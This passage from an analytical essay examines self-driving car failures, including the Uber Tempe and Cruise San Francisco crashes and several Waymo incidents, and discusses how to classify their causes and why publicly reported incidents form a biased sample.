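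Uber's software classified the woman crossing the road as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so she seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but then waited a second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

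The sensors worked, so the failures were in identifying her, in predicting her path and in the deliberate delay. The software didn't account for people crossing where they shouldn't, which even children know happens. Yet the NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

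The second case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise explained that its collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still. In this crash, the software had misidentified the impact as a side impact.

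The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Detection was partly at fault, because no sensor covered her whole body under the car. But she had been in front of the car a second earlier, and as with the officer in the November recall, the software did not infer that a person hidden from view was still there.

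Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe for the public and saying that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, so outsiders can now count them. The failures of 2026 came later in the chain from perception to action than the one in Tempe. There, the software tracked a person in the road for five seconds without braking, which did not happen in any of the Waymo cases above. The child in Santa Monica was hidden until the last moment, and the car appears to have braked at once.

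### Sorting failures by cause

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) covers far more failures than a close reading of a few cases could, but it doesn't favour one explanation over another. It analyses 5,328 disengagements that companies had reported to California. A disengagement is a moment when a test driver or the software itself ends automated driving. The paper attributes 64% of them to the machine-learning system, but that category includes both failures to recognise things and poor decisions. The data also come from test cars in 2014 to 2016, long before the current software.

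More recent data would have the same problem, because companies describe their own failures and have reasons to prefer some words to others. "Inappropriately prioritizing" one hazard over another sounds like something that needs adjustment, while failing to recognise a construction zone sounds like a failure of perception. Waymo used both descriptions in one sentence, so an analyst who had to record a single cause would have to guess.

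The categories also depend on where in the chain of events an analyst looks. One reasonable rule is to blame the first thing that went wrong. Another is to blame the last thing that could have prevented the outcome, which is roughly how NHTSA's investigators chose the critical reason in their survey of human crashes. The same failures then get different labels:

| Case | First thing that went wrong | Last thing that could have prevented it |
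|---|---|---|
| Coned lane, Bay Area | Construction zone possibly not recognised | Choice to drive between the cones |
| Hidden officer | Officer lost from view | Choice to move without a new signal |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong prediction about the bus | Rule that ranked moving above waiting |
| School bus, 12 January | Software unsure about the signals | Remote agent's answer |
| Floodwater, April | Depth of the water unknown | Choice to keep going |
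| Tempe | Pedestrian misidentified | Safety driver not watching |
| Cruise | Type of impact misjudged | Choice to pull over |

Under the first rule, problems of seeing and recognising dominate. Under the second, most of the failures count as bad decisions and two as human errors. A study could honestly report either result. End-to-end networks will make failures even harder to sort, because they may keep no intermediate record.

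Asking what would have prevented each failure is more useful than assigning a single cause, because the same failure can be preventable in several ways. In the case of the hidden officer, a better view would have helped, but the car wouldn't have needed one if its software had kept the order in memory.

### A biased sample

It is hard to draw conclusions from these cases because they come to public attention for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, and police officers and construction workers notice a car with no driver in a closed lane. Nobody reports a Waymo that loses track of a cyclist for half a second and brakes slightly late. Regulators are therefore more likely to hear about errors of meaning, where a car does something conspicuously strange, than about brief errors of perception that other sensors or a little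 spare distance make harmless.

The errors also differ by company. In Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes, the system often failed to detect the vehicle ahead. In most of the Waymo cases, the car, which has lidar and radar, detected something but responded wrongly. This difference is what one would expect if better sensors reduce errors of perception and leave mostly errors of understanding. But NHTSA selected the Tesla crashes for their poor visibility, which explains part of the contrast.

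The incidents are also rare per mile. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it covered about 23 million miles or more between 1 October and 9 November, when its cars entered closed lanes 11 times. That is roughly one entry per two million miles, a distance that would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year 200 years to cover. The rate per freeway closure must be far higher, since most of those miles were on city streets, but Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers, though people do drive into coned-off lanes, and five human drivers drove past the school bus in Austin.

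So the cases can't show which kind of failure is most common, or that Waymo's cars handle these scenes worse than people do on average. A biased selection of incidents can exaggerate how often a failure occurs, but it matters less for two other findings. The school-bus defect of 2025 and the hidden officer show that a car can detect what matters and still respond wrongly, however rarely that happens. The software also kept failing at lane closures after Waymo had studied the problem, collected examples and twice updated its cars, which biased selection can't explain.
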